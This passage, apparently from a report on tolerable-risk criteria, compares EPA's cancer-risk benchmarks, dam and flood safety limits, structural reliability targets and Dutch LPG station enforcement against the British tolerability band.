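The issue reached EPA in 1987, over vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make plastic. The Clean Air Act required EPA to set limits on hazardous air pollutants that gave "an ample margin of safety". EPA had interpreted this as requiring the lowest emissions that the best available technology could achieve, if going further would close much of an industry at a cost "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The same phrase is central to the British ALARP test.

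In *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found that this policy put technology ahead of health. EPA's lawyer had accepted at the hearing that, if a pollutant was certain to cause harm at 100 parts per million, the policy would let EPA set the limit at 99 if that was the best industry could do at a proportionate cost.

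The court instead required two steps. EPA first had to decide what level of risk was "safe", considering only health. Safe did not mean risk-free, and the court cited driving and breathing city air as activities that few people would call unsafe. EPA then had to add the ample margin, and could consider cost and technology in doing so. The court declined to say how EPA should decide what was safe, and gave no number.

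### How EPA filled in the numbers

In July 1988 EPA proposed four ways to carry out the health step. It could judge each case on all the health evidence, allow at most one cancer case a year, cap individual lifetime risk at 1 in 10,000, or cap it at 1 in a million. Most commenters favoured either the case-by-case approach or the cap of 1 in a million, and few supported the cap of 1 in 10,000.

EPA nevertheless made 1 in 10,000 its benchmark in the benzene rule of September 1989, combining it with elements of the other three approaches. The benchmark applies to a person who breathes the highest modelled concentration near a plant, 24 hours a day for 70 years. It is a presumption, so EPA can accept a higher risk or reject a lower one after considering the number of people exposed, the strength of the scientific evidence and illnesses other than cancer. EPA then tries to lower the risk to 1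 in a million or less for as many people as possible, as far as cost and technology allow.

EPA had compiled a survey of risks in American life to support its choice. The lifetime risks of early death in the survey ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, a range wide enough to support almost any limit. EPA conceded that no single factor in the survey defined what was acceptable. It also said that 1 in 10,000 was in line with many of its earlier decisions.

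That was true of only some decisions. The National Academies listed emissions that EPA had accepted earlier in the 1980s, with risks of 3 in 1,000 from zinc-oxide plants and secondary lead smelters, 1 in 1,000 from elemental phosphorus plants and 5 in 10,000 from uranium mill tailings. These risks were 5 to 30 times the new benchmark.

Two of the benzene decisions show how the rule worked:

| Source of benzene | Highest lifetime risk | EPA's decision |
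|---|---|---|
| Ethylbenzene and styrene plants | 2 in 100,000 | No new controls; they would cost $0.2 million a year and cut emissions by less than 1% |
| Storage tanks | Between 4 in 100,000 and 4 in 10,000 | New controls, bringing the risk down to 3 in 100,000 |

Neither outcome limited the most exposed person's risk to 1 in a million. EPA was satisfied because more than 99% of the people living within 50 kilometres of the benzene sources it considered would face a risk no higher than that. The lower figure therefore describes the protection EPA wants for most of the surrounding population, and a plant can lawfully exceed it. The Dutch limit and the British broadly acceptable level, by contrast, apply to each person separately.

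### Waste sites and 132 earlier decisions

EPA also uses the range in Superfund, its programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites. Kelly reports that the programme's 1986 manual set a target range for lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. The 1990 rules changed the lower end to 1 in a million and made it the "point of departure" for deciding how clean a site should be. A site manager could accept a higher risk within the range and, in some circumstances, go above 1 in 10,000. An EPA lawyer who helped draft the rules explained that a range let officials treat sites differently, whereas a strict single figure would rule out many remedies before anyone could compare them.

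New Jersey's policy on waste incinerators was even closer in form to the British scheme. The state regarded added risks below 1 in a million as negligible and those above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, and judged anything in between case by case. However, its figures were for risk over a lifetime, while HSE's were for risk per year.

Agencies' decisions are better evidence of what they tolerate than their written policies. In 1987 Travis and colleagues compared the cancer risks behind 132 federal regulatory decisions. Kelly summarises their result as a de facto acceptable level of about 1 in 10,000. This supports EPA's benchmark as a description of common practice, but Kelly also reports from the same study that the target risks in EPA's arsenic rules alone differed by a factor of a million.

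Travis (1988) argued that a risk level derived from such decisions, accounting for the size of the exposed population, could serve as an equitable standard for other regulations. EPA's administrator disagreed, maintaining that the Clean Air Act was so unusual that the acceptable risk levels set under it had little value for decisions under other laws. If EPA thought its figures should not be carried over to other American statutes, they seem to offer little support for a British limit on the risk from chemical explosions.

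### The range in 2025 and 2026

EPA still applies the two-step test, but now usually after setting a technology-based standard. According to the Congressional Research Service, EPA first bases limits for major sources on the best emission controls, and later reviews whether the remaining risk calls for stricter limits.

EPA recently reviewed the risk from plants that burn hazardous waste, for which it had set technology standards in 2005. It proposed the results in November 2025. *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants From Hazardous Waste Combustors* (2026), EPA's fact sheet on the final rule, reports that the agency found the risk acceptable and concluded that the existing standards already provided an ample margin of safety. EPA also found no new cost-effective way to reduce emissions further. The fact sheet doesn't give a figure for the risk.

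EPA can also tighten a standard without relying on the risk test. For another rule that took effect in 2026, covering plants that make polyether polyols, EPA first proposed a second review of the remaining cancer risk. It dropped that review and set its limits on ethylene oxide, a potent carcinogen, under the Act's provision for technology reviews.

### Dividing by 70

The American figures are lifetime risks, so comparing them with the band requires spreading each one over 70 years, as EPA does when it counts cancer cases. EPA estimated that about 400,000 people near the ethylbenzene and styrene plants faced lifetime risks below 1 in a million. If each person's risk were exactly 1 in a million, there would be 0.4 cases in 70 years, or one every 175 years. EPA estimated one every 300 years because most people's risk was lower.

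The table applies the conversion in both directions.

| Criterion | Over 70 years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| British ceiling | 1 in 143 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Highest emission risks on the National Academies' list | 1 in 333 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Hong Kong limit | 1 in 1,430 | 1 in 100,000 |
| EPA benchmark | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Dutch limit for homes; British broadly acceptable level | 1 in 14,300 | 1 in a million |
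| EPA aim; FDA level for animal drugs | 1 in a million | 1 in 70 million |
| Dutch negligible level, until 1993 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 100 million |

In yearly terms, the American range runs from 1.4 in a million down to 1.4 in 100 million. It overlaps with the British band only between 1 and 1.4 in a million. The British ceiling is 70 times EPA's benchmark, and HSE stops asking for improvements at close to the level where EPA starts to presume that a risk is unacceptable.

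The chemical store from the first section gives the nearby house a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, which passes in Britain and Hong Kong. If it instead leaked a carcinogen that gave someone at the house the same yearly chance of cancer, their lifetime risk would be 7 in 10,000, which is seven times EPA's benchmark.

The remaining differences make the American figures stricter still. EPA counts cancer cases, and many patients survive. If half the cases were fatal, the benchmark would correspond to 0.7 deaths per million people a year. EPA's estimates are also upper bounds, so the true risk is unlikely to be higher and may be far lower. Dutch and British analysts make cautious assumptions too, but HSE's inspectors expect that the estimated accident frequency may be too high or too low.

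A cancer death also usually comes decades after exposure began. Based on HSE's estimates of the years lost per death, 0.7 cancer deaths would take as many years of life as 0.3 accidental deaths. These adjustments are rough, but they all move the American range further from the British ceiling.

### The nearest match is Dutch

The converted American range closely resembles the scheme that Dutch ministers adopted in 1989, the year of EPA's benzene rule. EPA's upper figure is 1.4 times the Dutch maximum, and its lower figure is 1.4 times the Dutch negligible level. This comparison is fairer than the one with Britain because the Dutch limit, like EPA's range, assumes a person who is always at the same spot.

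The Dutch and American upper limits nearly match, but probably not because one government copied the other. The Dutch maximum came from the LPG policy, which dealt with explosions and fires and was five years older than EPA's rule. The two governments thus reached nearly the same limit for people living beside a plant by different routes and for different kinds of death. This is some of the better evidence for a consensus, although it supports a yearly ceiling near 1 in a million and counts against one of 1 in 10,000.

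The closeness of the American and Dutch limits is only moderate evidence of agreement. EPA considered just two caps on individual risk, both powers of ten, and one of them had to be nearer the Dutch limit. If EPA had followed the commenters who wanted a cap of 1 in a million over a lifetime, the American limit would have been 70 times stricter than the Dutch one. The lower ends of the two ranges are weaker evidence, because Dutch ministers soon dropped theirs as impractical. EPA has been able to keep a similar figure because it is a goal that can be relaxed on grounds of cost.

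The American and British systems have a similar structure, although their upper levels of risk differ by a factor of 70. In both, the regulator sets the upper level without regard to cost, then weighs the cost of further reductions below it. The American court derived this arrangement from the wording of the Clean Air Act in 1987, before HSE published its scheme, so it probably owes nothing to HSE. Lawyers and safety officials in the two countries seem to have found the same way to reconcile a minimum of protection for everyone with limited budgets.

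## Dams, flood defences and building codes compared with the band

Dam agencies in the United States and Australia use a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the top of the band, and most of them took it from HSE. Dutch flood policy uses 1 in 100,000, with a measure of risk taken from the Dutch rules for factories. Neither field is therefore much of an independent check on the band. Building codes come from a separate engineering tradition, but their figures are for the chance that part of a structure fails, not the chance that somebody dies.

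### The limits for dams

The Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD), a voluntary association of organisations and professionals, advised in 2003 that an existing dam should not expose the person most at risk to an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000. Its limit for a new dam or a major enlargement was 1 in 100,000. ANCOLD says its revised guidelines use essentially the same framework. Safavian and van Heerden, in *Risk-based approach for safety review of tailings dams*, quote the same 1 in 10,000 limit for existing dams from the 2022 edition.

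The two main American agencies own the dams they judge, so they set limits for themselves. The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) uses a limit of 1 in 10,000 for both new and existing dams, although USACE (2014) expected modern designs to achieve a lower risk under ALARP. USACE's *Spillway Inspection Instructions* (2026) still cited the 2014 regulation. The Bureau of Reclamation supplies water in the western states and is responsible for 360 dams and dikes whose failure could do serious harm. Under its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), the case for action grows stronger as a dam's chance of failing rises above 1 in 10,000 a year.

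| Dams covered | Existing dams, per year | New dams, per year | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dams | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Death of the person most at risk |
| Army Corps dams | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000, with less expected under ALARP | Death of the person most at risk and, separately, failure of the dam |
| Reclamation dams | 1 in 10,000 | "Comfortably below" the guideline | Failure of the dam |

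The Bureau of Reclamation treats the chance that a dam fails as roughly equal to the risk for the most exposed person, which is reasonable for someone in the first house below the dam. But its *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation's Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) also states that a failure typically kills only a few per cent of the people in the flooded area. If it kills 3%, a dam exactly at the guideline exposes the average resident there to a risk of death of 3 in a million a year, near the bottom of the band.

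Safavian and van Heerden studied an existing dam that holds back mine waste. They estimated its chance of failing at 8.5 in a million a year and the individual risk at about 4 in a million. This individual risk is less than a twentieth of ANCOLD's limit for Australian dams, but about four times the criterion New South Wales applies to homes near a new chemical plant.

### Dams that could kill many people

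All three bodies also limit the risk of accidents that kill many people, and their limits for existing dams amount to about 0.001 expected deaths a year. A failure that would kill 10 people may happen at most once in 10,000 years, and one that would kill 100 people at most once in 100,000 years. The limit for 50 deaths, once in 50,000 years, is ten times stricter than HSE's proposed limit and 50 times looser than the Dutch criterion for chemical plants.

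ANCOLD's permitted frequency of failure falls as the possible death toll rises, but only down to a floor. For existing dams, that floor was 1 in a million a year in 1994, and the committee raised it to 1 in 100,000 in 2003. An existing dam that could kill 10,000 people was therefore allowed the same chance of failing as one that could kill 100. ANCOLD said that its floor had no precedent, but that engineers could not realistically assure a lower risk. Builders had used very poor methods for many old dams, and the only alternative to accepting the floor was to abandon them.

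Reclamation's floor is 1 in a million, because it would rather spend money on dams that are more likely to fail. USACE instead makes an exception for dams whose failure could kill 1,000 people or more, and officials review the benefits and risks of each one case by case.

### What the dam agencies took from HSE

Hartford's *Tolerability of Risk and ALARP* traces how the British approach spread through the dam industry, with help from Rimington, HSE's former director general. BC Hydro, the Canadian electricity company where Hartford works, was the first to apply HSE's scheme to dams, in 1993. ANCOLD, USACE and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees private hydroelectric dams in the United States, later cited HSE's 2001 document to support their own criteria.

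The agencies acknowledge HSE's influence. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), a chapter of a manual it shares with USACE, describes HSE's framework as the basis for much of the world's guidance on dam risk. FERC's *Introduction to Risk Informed Decision Making* (2020) repeats that sentence almost word for word. USACE wrote that its individual limit for existing dams follows ANCOLD's, and in 2006 the dam safety committee of New South Wales noted that its limit was the same as ANCOLD's and HSE's. These limits should count as one judgement, the British one that the band already includes.

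Reclamation has a better claim to have worked out its own figure, because its first guidelines, issued in 1997, started from how often dams had failed. When its Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, the agency's dams had operated for a combined total of about 10,300 years. One failure in that time is close to 1 in 10,000 per dam per year, and Reclamation wanted a lower rate in future.

One failure in 10,300 years is very little data, and the standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800 a year. Records for all American dams are better evidence for the figure. Two studies from the 1980s found overall failure rates of 1.4 and 2.6 in 10,000 a year, and later studies found 0.8 in 10,000 for dams that had survived their first five years.

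Even a precise failure rate would not show how much risk people tolerate. The Teton Dam failure led Congress to pass a dam safety law in 1978, so the public had just found the old rate unacceptable. If all 360 dams and dikes were exactly at the guideline, Reclamation could expect one to fail about every 28 years. Reclamation says it is comfortable with the overall risk if every dam stays below the guideline.

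The agency has since added other reasons. In 2011 the first reason it listed was that other organisations used the same limit. It also traced that limit to HSE's work on oil and gas after the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988, although HSE had published the figure for nuclear stations in February 1988. It said the guideline roughly matched thresholds in aviation, environmental protection, and food and drug regulation, but admitted that documents giving those thresholds were extremely hard to find. At least some of this match probably comes from a confusion of units, since the American cancer figures are lifetime risks.

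For the 2022 edition, officials wanted an explanation that would convince a layperson. They divided the number of deaths in the United States in 2019 by the population and got about 0.009, which is roughly 90 times the guideline. A dam at the guideline therefore adds little to the average American's risk of dying. But that average includes the very old. An extra risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would double the risk of dying for girls aged 6 to 12 in Denmark, the group whose death rate the Danish consultant used. Like HSE, Reclamation has kept the same figure but changed its reasons for it.

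### Why dams fit the British scheme badly

Rimington told Hartford that the British scheme assumes risk is "malleable", meaning that the owner can keep reducing it as technology improves. He thought the scheme less suited to long-lasting fixed structures that are expensive to strengthen. A chemical company can reduce its stock of chemicals or replace a valve, but the owner of an old earth dam may have to choose between rebuilding it and draining the reservoir.

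This helps to explain why ANCOLD is ten times stricter with new dams, and why dam agencies adopted HSE's upper limit but made little use of the lower one. USACE considers it inappropriate to manage any of its dams as a broadly acceptable risk, because of the nature of the hazard. In a training presentation, the Bureau of Reclamation labelled the lower boundary of the tolerable region "1 / 1,000,000 ?", with the question mark.

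The New South Wales limits are hard to explain as one society's view of tolerable risk. In 2006 the dam committee allowed a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year from a new dam, ten times the planning department's criterion of 1 in a million for homes near a new chemical plant. For existing sites, the department's threshold for reviewing a plant is a tenth of the risk the committee tolerated from a dam.

ANCOLD's limits allow people below an old dam to bear ten times the risk of people below a new one. Dams supply water and prevent floods, so the people below them arguably benefit more than a factory's neighbours do. That could justify different limits for dams and factories, but not for old and new dams. Nielsen and Buckman, writing about dams in Queensland, argue that individual limits rest on fairness, and that a single limit of less than 1 in 100,000 a year would be reasonable. If the limit is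 meant to protect people equally, they are right that the dam's age should not matter. ANCOLD's two limits make more sense as a judgement about what owners can afford.

USACE also now gives more weight to cost. Its 2014 regulation required it to bring risks down to the limit whatever the expense, except in extraordinary circumstances. *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (USACE, 2022) allows those circumstances to include cases where the costs of reducing the risk exceed the benefits. The agency revised this guidance in August 2025, according to the Whole Building Design Guide, and plans to merge it into the older regulation.

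### The Dutch standard for floods

The Netherlands used to set its flood standards mainly by weighing the cost of stronger dikes against the damage they would prevent, with each death counted as a sum of money. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005 and killed more than 1,100 people, a disaster on that scale in the Dutch delta no longer seemed far-fetched. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, an article on the revision of the policy, reports that the government decided to consider deaths separately, and describes a study the government commissioned on whether the approach used for industrial hazards would work for floods.

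In 2014 the Dutch government proposed a basic safety level that would limit the risk of death from flooding to 1 in 100,000 a year for everyone living behind the main flood defences. This is ten times the risk allowed for homes near a factory. TU Delft attributes the difference to the policy factor, which is higher for floods because people behind a dike benefit from living in a prosperous delta.

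Cost is a likely reason too. As with a factory, engineers divide the limit by the chance of death, which TU Delft conservatively puts at 10% for a flood:

permitted flood frequency = 1/100,000 ÷ 0.1 = 1 in 10,000 a year

With the industrial limit of 1 in a million, the same dike could fail only once in 100,000 years.

The result depends heavily on how deadly the flood would be. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* gives lower average death rates: 1% for sudden, severe coastal floods and 0.5% for river floods with a long warning. Those rates apply to people still there when the water arrives, so evacuation lowers the risk further.

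| Chance of dying in a flood | Permitted flood frequency |
|---|---|
| 10% | Once in 10,000 years |
| 1% | Once in 1,000 years |
| 0.5% | Once in 500 years |
| 0.5%, if three-quarters of residents leave in time | Once in 125 years |

Few towns would want a dike that fails once in 125 years, even if nearly everyone escaped. The engineers therefore also consider economic damage and societal risk, and can use whichever criterion is strictest. TU Delft's example divides the country into 100 areas and allows floods that kill N or more people in one area a yearly frequency of at most 0.11/N². Above about 33 deaths, this is stricter than a limit of one flood in 10,000 years, but it is still about 110 times looser than the Dutch line for a chemical plant.

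American levees have a looser individual limit than Dutch dikes. USACE (2019) sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 a year for the people most at risk behind a levee. If a person there had a 10% chance of dying when the levee failed, it could fail once in 1,000 years and still meet the limit, ten times as often as the Dutch dike. Both limits are within the band, which is wide enough to include two quite different policies.

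Dutch officials took the measure of risk in their flood standard from industrial safety policy, so the two standards are not independent. They knew the industrial limit of 1 in a million well but chose a looser limit for floods, which counts against the idea that the Dutch have a single tolerable level for risks people do not choose.

### The reliability index

Structural engineers have their own measure of safety, the reliability index. It is often written β, but has nothing to do with the Dutch policy factor of the same name. In its simplest form it compares the average safety margin with the uncertainty about that margin:

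β = (average strength − average load) ÷ standard deviation of the difference

Suppose a beam can carry 300 kilonewtons on average and the heaviest load in a year averages 100, each with a standard deviation of 30. The average margin is 200 and its standard deviation is √(30² + 30²), or about 42, so β, the ratio of the two, is about 4.7. If strength and load both follow normal curves, the chance that the load exceeds the strength is the area under a normal curve more than 4.7 standard deviations below the mean, about 1.3 in a million.

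Small changes in β make a large difference to the probability:

| Reliability index | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3.7 | 1 in 9,300 |
| 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 4.7 | 1 in 770,000 |
| 5.2 | 1 in 10 million |

A reliability index also depends on the period it covers. The 2002 edition of EN 1990, the Eurocode that sets out the basis of structural design in Europe, recommended an index of 4.7 for one year or 3.8 for 50 years for an ordinary building. These are nearly the same requirement, because 3.8 corresponds to a 1 in 14,000 chance of failure over 50 years, or about 1.4 in a million a year. The second-generation edition of 2023 keeps the 50-year figure of 3.8.

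ASCE 7-22, the current loading standard of the American Society of Civil Engineers, also gives its index for 50 years. ISO 2394, the international standard on structural reliability, uses one year in its 2015 edition. Once all three are in yearly probabilities, they compare as follows:

| Standard | Ordinary building, per year | Range across building types and failures, per year |
|---|---|---|
| EN 1990 | 1.3 in a million | About 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million |
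| ISO 2394 | About 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million |
| ASCE 7-22, loads such as wind and snow | 3 in 100,000 if failure is gradual and stays local; 7 in 10 million if it is sudden and spreads | 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 10 million |
| ASCE 7-22, earthquakes | About 2 in 10,000 | Stricter for hospitals and other essential buildings |

The European figure for an ordinary building is very close to 1 in a million. It is weak support for the band, because it is one value from a set that runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million.

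### Targets taken from existing buildings

Most of these targets are calibrated to past practice. Code writers calculate the reliability index of beams and columns that satisfy the old rules, and choose a target close to the results. They then adjust the safety factors so that new designs fall near the target more consistently than the old ones did.

In a 1980 report for the National Bureau of Standards, Bruce Ellingwood and colleagues found that existing American building designs had a reliability index of about 3 for ordinary loads such as furniture and snow, about 2.5 when wind was included and about 1.75 for earthquakes. They largely kept these differences in the new rules. Over 50 years, an index of 3 means a 1 in 740 chance of failure, and an index of 1.75 means 1 in 25. This 30-fold difference was a result of the old rules, not of a decision that people should tolerate more risk from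 earthquakes. Making every building as safe in an earthquake as under snow would have been very expensive.

Calibration resembles Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from accident records, and has a similar weakness. It assumes that existing buildings are about as safe as they should be. They could be safer than people would pay for, since collapses are rare and occupants seldom know what the extra steel costs.

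The index also depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. If an engineer replaces the normal curve for wind load with one that allows more extreme storms, a beam's index falls, although the beam is no weaker. Two codes with different targets may therefore produce equally safe buildings. The same problem led the Dutch to require one program for calculating industrial risk.

### The life-quality approach

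ISO 2394 also has a way of setting a minimum that does not rely on old buildings. It uses the life-quality index, which Jatin Nathwani, Niels Lind and Mahesh Pandey developed in the 1990s to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. A common form is:

life quality = g^q × e

Here g is income per person, e is life expectancy, and q reflects how much people value income compared with a longer life. In the original version q was about one-seventh. A safety measure passes if it doesn't lower the index. At that value of q, a measure that costs people 1% of their income must raise life expectancy by at least 0.14%, or about 42 days in a life of 80 years.

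The method puts a monetary value on reducing a risk in the band. Removing a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which shortens life by an average of 117 days, would be worth almost 3% of income. Removing a risk of 1 in a million a year would be worth a hundredth of that, or about £9 a year to someone with an income of £30,000.

The minimum targets in ISO 2394 depend on how much extra safety costs, so there is no single limit. They are equivalent to a failure chance of about 1 in 1,000 a year where extra safety is expensive, 1 in 10,000 where the cost is moderate, and 1 in 100,000 where it is cheap. These figures look like the powers of ten that regulators use for individual risk, but they vary with the cost of safety, whereas HSE's ceiling applies whatever the cost.

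### From a failed beam to a death

Converting a probability of failure into an individual risk takes several uncertain steps. In most codes, failure means that one part of a structure can no longer carry its load. Other parts may take over the load, so the building may not collapse. If it does collapse, the people who use it may be elsewhere or may survive.

Suppose a structural part just meets the European target of a 1.3 in a million chance of failure per year, its failure always makes the house collapse, and the collapse kills 10% of the people inside. A resident who is at home 70% of the time faces a yearly risk of 1.3 in a million × 0.1 × 0.7, or about 1 in 11 million. That is well below the bottom of the band. A house has many parts, which would raise the figure, but most of them could fail without killing anyone.

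The calculation also leaves out human error. A designer who misreads a load or a builder who omits reinforcement can make a structure far weaker than the code assumes, and such mistakes cause a large share of real collapses. TU Delft puts the average risk of death from structural failure at about 1 in 10 million a year. This is close to the result in the example only by coincidence, since TU Delft's figure includes deaths caused by mistakes and the calculation does not.

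Structural engineers have occasionally set a limit on the risk of death itself. The 1998 edition of ISO 2394 suggested that the yearly chance of failure multiplied by the chance of death in a failure should be below 1 in a million. If the chance of death in a failure is 10%, the yearly chance of failure would have to be below 1 in 100,000. The Dutch use the same calculation for dikes, and the 1-in-a-million limit is the one they apply to factories. They had used that limit for more than a decade by 1998, so its appearance in the standard is weak evidence that structural engineers reached it independently.

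Earthquake design allows a much higher risk. The target in ASCE 7-22 is, in most places, a 1% chance that an ordinary building collapses in 50 years, or about 2 in 10,000 a year. With the same assumptions about deaths and time at home, the resident's risk is 14 in a million a year. That is inside the band, but 14 times the Dutch limit for a factory's neighbours and more than 150 times the risk in the European example. Both buildings comply with a modern code, and the gap between them comes more from the cost of resisting earthquakes than from any shared view of how much risk is tolerable.

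## Whether the numbers decide anything in practice

A government can adopt a strict risk limit and still leave thousands of people exposed to more risk than the limit allows. The Dutch limit of 1 in a million a year is a good test of whether such limits affect decisions in practice, because it is among the strictest for existing sites and has been legally binding since 2004.

### Dutch filling stations above the limit

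About 800 LPG stations exceeded the limits that Dutch ministers sent to parliament in 1984. According to Ale, the government dealt with only 204 of them, for lack of money, and put off the rest. Officials did not list the outstanding cases until after the Enschede explosion in 2000. In 2003 RIVM estimated that at least 37,000 residents still faced a risk above 1 in a million a year, including 14,000 near LPG stations and 19,000 near airports.

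The government set a looser limit for airports. A new aviation law allowed people near a runway to face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times the risk allowed beside a factory. RIVM thought politicians could justify such exceptions where equal protection would be very expensive, provided they made the choice openly. It also noted that people tend to find safety measures too expensive before a disaster but seem not to mind the cost just after one.

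The 2004 decree instead gave LPG stations until October 2007 to bring the risk at nearby homes down to 1 in 100,000 a year, and until January 2010 to bring it down to 1 in a million. The environment minister had at first given priority to stations that also posed a high societal risk. The government dropped that condition in 2004 because it by then had enough money to deal with every station above 1 in 100,000.

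A 2003 inventory had found 253 stations that might be above that level. VROM-Inspectie's *Sanering LPG-tankstations* describes visits by the environment ministry's inspectors to 81 stations in 2006. Every owner who had received compensation for giving up LPG had stopped selling it. Progress was slower at 38 stations that local authorities had not reported to the ministry. Sixteen of these still exceeded 1 in 100,000, and the authorities had taken no concrete action, although nearly all of them knew about the problem. At nine of the 16, plans to move the point where tankers connect their hoses were generally on hold until the government published shorter safety distances.

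The limit thus had much more effect once the government had put it into law and was paying owners to comply.

### The same limit at a shorter distance

The shorter distances followed an agreement with the LPG industry in 2005. Companies promised to give their tankers a heat-resistant coating and better hoses by 2010. Analysts then assumed that a tanker was 20 times less likely to burst in a fire and that a hose was 10 times less likely to break. The limit remained 1 in a million, but the distance between homes and the filling point fell:

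| LPG delivered per year | Distance in the 2004 rules | Distance after the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1,500 m³ | 110 m | 40 m |
| 500 to 1,000 m³ | 45 m | 35 m |
| Under 500 m³ | 45 m | 25 m |

European law later undermined the agreement. The European Court of Justice ruled that a permit may not impose stricter construction rules on tankers than the international agreement on road transport does, so Dutch authorities cannot require the coating (van der Linden and Stam, 2022, *Effect van risicoreducerende maatregelen op het plaatsgebonden risico van LPG-tankstations*). Most Dutch tankers probably have both improvements anyway, but without them the distance needed to meet the limit could more than double.

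The legal distances still assume the coating. *De kans op verladingsincidenten bij bevoorrading van LPG-tankstations* (van der Linden, Kooi and Uijt de Haag, 2026) compares them with recalculated distances and finds them too short for stations that receive 900 m³ or more a year, unless the station protects the tanker well from collisions and nearby fires. A busy station without that protection can comply with the legal distance and still expose a house to a calculated risk above 1 in a million.

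### Seven analyses of one ammonia plant

Enforcing a limit also requires a reliable estimate of the risk. Between 1998 and 2001 the European Union paid for a test of how much such estimates depend on who makes them. Seven teams from six countries analysed the same ammonia store. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and HSE. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results.

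The site had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and lorries. All seven teams received the same documents and could visit the site and question its staff. They first identified the possible accidents, then calculated the risks with their own methods. They also analysed the same 11 accidents, which one team had picked as the most important for the site. That team judged likelihood by counting how many separate failures an accident would need, and the other six estimated frequencies.

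For some accidents, the teams' frequency estimates differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. The widest gap was for an ammonia hose or arm coming loose while a lorry unloaded. One team expected this about once in 270 years and another once in 6.7 million years. The teams disagreed partly because the descriptions of the accidents were ambiguous. For a break in the main supply pipe, for example, one team counted 10 metres of pipe and another 1,000.

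The participants then agreed on common pipe lengths, numbers of deliveries and similar details, and the six teams made new estimates. For most accidents, these estimates differed by a factor of 10 to 100, so the disagreement over a single accident could still be as wide as the whole band. For the unloading accident, the factor was still 14,000. The team with the highest figure had included the chance that the lorry would drive off or that someone would connect the arm badly. No general failure data existed for these causes, so the team had to guess, and those guesses accounted for most of its estimate.

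Estimates of the consequences also varied. If a ship's tank burst and spilled ammonia on the water, the teams estimated that between 8% and 60% of it would evaporate. For calm weather, their estimates of the distance at which the gas could still kill 1% of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

Lauridsen and colleagues compared five teams' location-based risk contours by converting each contour into a circle of equal area. The last column applies their results to an imaginary house 1,000 metres from the circles' centre.

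| Team | Radius for 1 in 100,000 a year | Radius for 1 in a million a year | Risk at the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 565 m | 1,325 m | Between the two levels |
| 2 | 125 m | 925 m | Below 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1,310 m | 1,676 m | Above 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 545 m | 820 m | Below 1 in a million |
| 5 | 530 m | 1,150 m | Between the two levels |

The highest estimate for the house is more than ten times the lowest, a gap at least half as wide as the band on a logarithmic scale. A Dutch planner would approve the house on the figures from teams 2 and 4 and refuse it on those from the other three. In Hong Kong, where the limit is 1 in 100,000, a planner would refuse it only on team 3's figures.

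The choice of analyst can matter more than the choice of limit. A country with Hong Kong's limit and team 3's methods would keep homes 1,310 metres away, while one with the stricter Dutch limit and team 4's methods would allow them at 820 metres. Lauridsen and colleagues likewise concluded that differences between risk assessments could affect planning more than the type of planning method. Matching national limits are therefore weak evidence that two countries protect people equally, unless their analysts also calculate risk the same way.

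### One program for every site

The Netherlands responded by making everyone use the same method. Since January 2008, companies have had to use the program SAFETI-NL. Experience has shown that different analysts can get significantly different answers from the same program, so the Dutch rules also prescribe which accidents to consider and how often to assume they happen.

Two companies with identical sites should now get nearly the same result, which is fair to both and makes it harder to shop around for a favourable analyst. But if a prescribed figure is wrong, every calculation that uses it will be wrong in the same direction.

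Such errors are hard to find, as the figure for a broken LPG hose shows. The rules put the chance of a break at 1 in 5 million per delivery. Van der Linden and colleagues found that the prescribed failure rates rested on old sources that were hard to trace, so they made new estimates from American accident records for 2000 to 2024. Their estimates for a broken hose were three to eight times the prescribed figure. At a station with 70 deliveries a year, the highest new estimate implies one break in about 9,500 years, compared with one in about 71,000 under the prescribed figure.

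They nevertheless recommended keeping the old figure. Dutch equipment and procedures are probably safer than American ones, but they could not fully adjust for this, so they treated their estimates as an upper bound. They put the total uncertainty at a factor of ten or more. For a leaking hose, they found the prescribed frequency about 20 times too high, but correcting it would hardly move the risk contour because the effects of a leak reach only 10 to 15 metres.

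Standard failure rates can also weaken the incentive to improve. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency pointed out that a company with extra safety equipment gets the same calculated risk as one without it. The LPG industry got credit for its coating and hoses only after negotiating a change for all its tankers. In Britain, HSE keeps planning advice consistent in another way, by doing the calculations itself. It starts from standard failure rates, which its specialists can adjust for a particular site.

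### What British inspectors check first

The ends of the band matter less when HSE judges the safety of an existing plant. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations. Inspectors were to expect good practice as a minimum, whatever the calculated risk. If the risk was in the tolerable region, the operator also had to explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it had not done so. It could often do this without figures. The assessment team then decided together whether the risk was ALARP.

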